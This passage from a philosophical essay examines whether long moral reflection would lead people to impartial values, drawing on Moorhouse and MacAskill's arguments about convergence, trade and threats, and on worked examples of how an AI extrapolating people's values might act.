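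Critics can question whether the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is consistent. If he minds pain once Tuesday arrives, he will regret the agonising operation he calmly booked on Monday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's own observation that the man's earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses the same example to question whether any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. These doubts have much less force against ordinary partiality, because a father who would save his own child before two strangers may never regret it.

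Correcting errors would therefore reduce selfishness and partiality, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has shown that it would eliminate them.

### From judgement to action

Even people who became convinced that strangers count equally might not act on that belief, just as ethicists eat meat more often than their stated views would suggest. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this problem arises on both main theories of moral motivation. If people can believe that an act is wrong without being any less inclined to do it, a whole society could find the right moral view and ignore it. If moral beliefs always motivate, people have a reason to avoid learning moral truths that would require them to make sacrifices, which may be why they dislike lectures about giving to charity.

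Reflection also guides only people who want to do whatever turns out to be best. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that most people aren't like this. Someone may help the poor because she cares about them, and continue even if she learns that another cause would do more good. A man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he could no longer justify favouring her over a stranger, but he will probably buy the present anyway.

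An AI acting on people's behalf could overcome weakness of will, but its designers would still have to decide what to extrapolate. If they chose the man's eventual moral judgement, the AI would give the money to a stranger. If they chose what he would want for himself and his partner once he had his facts right, it might buy her the present. Yudkowsky's appeal to the people "we wished we were" supports giving to the stranger only if the man wishes he were less attached to his partner.

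A more hopeful argument is that future people will be so rich that even a weak concern for others will determine most of their spending. Suppose a woman spends x dollars a year on herself and gets satisfaction equal to the natural logarithm of x, so that each extra dollar is worth 1/x to her. Each dollar she spends on others is always worth one millionth. She keeps spending on herself until

1/x = 1/1,000,000,

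which happens at $1 million, and gives away the rest. With an income of $50,000 she gives nothing, and with $1 billion she gives 99.9%. Her values are the same in both cases.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force, and expect altruistic spending to take a larger share in future. But selfish desires needn't fade as people get richer. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want more monuments than her rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They put billionaires' giving at about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill adds that billionaires give barely a greater share of their wealth than the middle class. These figures are weak evidence of selfishness, since a billionaire who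 plans to leave everything to charity may give little while she is alive. Generous spending also needn't be impartial, because the rich might spend the money on a religion or a nation.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider whether altruists might gradually come to own most of the world's wealth because they save more for future people. They reply that selfish people and fanatics can be patient too, and that the biggest decisions may come before altruists have had time to accumulate that much wealth.

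### Whether people who start apart end together

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people with power would converge on the correct moral view and also be motivated to act on it. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but this is only weak evidence that their values would converge, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied desires both want to cure malaria. If technology later let them design whole lives, the first might create lives of endless bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would consider poor lives.

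People also have practical reasons to go along with those around them. In 1890, the Mormon church was under heavy pressure from the US government to give up polygamy, and it did so after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but their agreement with other Americans isn't good evidence that both groups reached this view by reflecting.

Present agreement may also reflect how little thinking anyone has done. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to a walk from a shared starting point. If two people set off in directions that differ by 10 degrees, they are less than 2 metres apart after walking 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

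This comparison shows that people who agree now may not agree later, but it doesn't show that they will drift apart, because it assumes the walkers are on flat ground. If they were on the sides of a valley and always walked downhill, they would get closer together the further they went. The two sides disagree about whether moral reflection similarly draws people towards the same values.

Past moral progress might be a sign that reflection leads to impartial values. Surveys show values in richer societies shifting in similar directions, and most undemocratic governments now claim to be democratic. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who hold modern values will naturally see history as progress towards them. The trend may also owe more to who won wars, or to what suits an industrial economy, than to better reasoning. Many of the gains came when mistreated groups protested and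 organised, which animals such as chickens can't do.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer see evidence in the world's ethical traditions that reflection tends to lead towards impartial values. Crisp reports that they cite Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers in support of universal benevolence. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly tie duties to roles and relationships, and that an egoist could equally cite their approval of some self-love. The Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want to be treated, appears in many traditions but is also compatible with every father putting his own child first.

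Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence is that correcting people's mistakes would still leave some details of their values open, which they call free parameters. The argument applies if there are no moral facts independent of what people would value on reflection. Suppose two people become classical utilitarians, who think that only pleasure and pain matter and that everyone's count equally. They would still have to decide which experiences are best and what kinds of minds to create. Small differences in their answers could lead them to want entirely different futures.

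That is a strong argument against everyone agreeing on a single best future, which is what Moorhouse and MacAskill need to rule out. But because both utilitarians are already impartial, it is a much weaker argument against everyone becoming impartial.

The choices that the method of reflection leaves open are a bigger threat to impartiality. A person has to decide how much to trust her first intuitions, how much to value simple principles, and how far to move from her present views. Suppose a woman feels sure that she should save her own son before two strangers, but finds that counting everyone equally is a simpler principle. She could give more weight to simplicity and become impartial, or give more weight to her intuition and stay partial, without making an error of fact or logic either way.

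Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there are independent moral facts, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs but less likely to act on them, because the truth may be very far from what they want. They also doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences seem to them too weak to lead everyone to the same specific values, so they think it more likely that either almost nobody converges or many kinds of minds do. Impartiality is less specific, and shared human sympathy may be enough to make nearly everyone give strangers some weight, but love of one's own children is just as widely shared and may keep people partial.

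### Trade between groups that never agree

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. In one example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob about litter, so he agrees to recycle if she stops littering, and each thinks the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with conventional values might want the Milky Way, while a small group of utilitarians would be content with distant galaxies. Each group could get nearly everything it wants without persuading the other. Similarly, a minority who care about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them well, if good treatment is cheap.

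Trade can produce an impartial result only if some people have both impartial values and resources to bargain with. They could be a small minority, but if only a handful of people hold power, that handful may not include anyone with impartial values. Trade also works badly when every group wants as much as possible of the same resources. For example, two groups who want to fill the universe with temples to different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

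Threats are more worrying. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care hand over their resources. People with impartial concern are especially vulnerable to such threats because they care what happens to everyone, and they may be less willing to make threats themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, on views that give suffering extra weight, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Taking all this into account, MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will be worth 5% to 10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1% in *What We Owe the Future*.

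### What carries over from the experiments

The time-pressure experiments on giving can't settle any of this, because ten extra seconds give a player no new arguments. If people change their values only when they meet a consideration they hadn't thought of, these experiments would show no effect, whether a century of inquiry would make everyone impartial or selfish.

Other findings are more informative if their causes would still operate in someone with plenty of time and no false beliefs. In the drift-diffusion model, a person's starting point stops mattering if she has enough time. The woman in the earlier example moves towards giving with 52% of her steps. If each threshold were 50 steps from the midpoint instead of four, she would give about 98% of the time, whether she started at the midpoint or one step towards keeping.

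But the way she weighs each consideration matters more as she thinks for longer. Suppose a man faces the same choice and moves towards giving with only 48% of his steps. Starting from the midpoint, they give as follows:

| Steps from the midpoint to each threshold | Woman gives | Man gives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 42% |
| 50 | 98% | 2% |

More thought has made each of them more certain and increased their disagreement. Nobody knows whether years of ethical inquiry resemble this model, in which people never change how they weigh things. Still, the model gives us a reason to expect initial values to matter after long reflection, even if first impulses don't.

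Some self-serving reasoning would survive idealised reflection. Full information would remove excuses that depend on uncertainty about the facts, such as doubt about whether a charity works, but not those that depend on how someone weighs competing principles. A selfish man could spend a thousand years finding sound arguments for personal freedom and never look for any about poverty.

The findings about procedure probably carry over best to idealised reflection, because any method of idealisation has to specify the things that experimenters varied. A designer must decide whether people do the veil-of-ignorance exercise or see films like the one about factory farms, and in what order. Some of these effects might disappear if everyone eventually saw everything, but they would persist if early conclusions determined which arguments people later took seriously.

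Professional ethicists are among the closest real examples of long reflection, and they still disagree about questions such as eating meat. Crisp thinks that agreement between the main moral theories looks as distant as it did a century ago. But careers are short, and philosophers gain little professionally by agreeing, so their disagreement isn't strong evidence about what would happen with unlimited time.

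### Two people and two procedures

Suppose Carl values a dollar's worth of benefit to a stranger at 30 cents, and Ruth values it at 50 cents. An impartial person would value it at a full dollar. A charity produces $5 of benefit for each dollar it receives, but Carl believes the figure is $1 and Ruth believes it is $10. Carl therefore thinks giving a dollar does 30 cents' worth of good by his standards, so he keeps his money. Ruth thinks it does $5 worth by hers, so she gives.

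One procedure only corrects Carl and Ruth's beliefs about the charity. The other also amplifies their leanings, because each looks for arguments that support the view they already have. Each person's weight on strangers moves away from 0.4, the midpoint of their starting weights, with the distance growing by 50% each round until the weight reaches 0 or 1. After five rounds, Carl's weight is 0 and Ruth's is 1.

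| | Carl | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Value of giving $1, before reflection | $0.30 | $5.00 |
| After correcting beliefs | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| After correcting beliefs and amplifying leanings | $0 | $5.00 |

With their beliefs corrected, both give to this charity, because each dollar given is worth more than a dollar to them. But their values haven't converged. If another charity turned each dollar into $2.50 of benefit, each dollar given would be worth 75 cents to Carl and $1.25 to Ruth, so only she would donate. Under the procedure that amplifies leanings, Ruth becomes fully impartial and Carl becomes a complete egoist, even though both know all the facts and each may be glad to have thought it through.

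If an AI extrapolated only one of them, its actions would depend heavily on which one its designers picked. The designers could choose someone like Ruth, or people who have already given a kidney to a stranger, but they would then be using their own values to decide whose values count. An AI could instead extrapolate both and act only where they agreed. It would support the first charity under the correcting procedure, but after amplification it would find no shared wish to give.

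Carl and Ruth might still trade. Suppose Carl could spend $1 to stop polluting a stream, which would benefit people downstream by $5. He doesn't care about them, but he will stop if Ruth pays him $2, leaving him $1 better off. This works only if Ruth's values are represented and she has something to offer. Carl must also be unable to demand more by threatening to pollute other streams, so the bargaining rules matter as much as the method of reflection.

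The designers could also run several procedures and compare the results before acting on any of them. In this example, Ruth gives to the first charity under both procedures, while Carl gives under one and refuses under the other. The designers could be fairly confident that Ruth would support the donation on reflection. For Carl, they would first have to decide whether searching for arguments for one's own side counts as reflection or as a failure of it. Correcting his beliefs about the charity doesn't answer that question.
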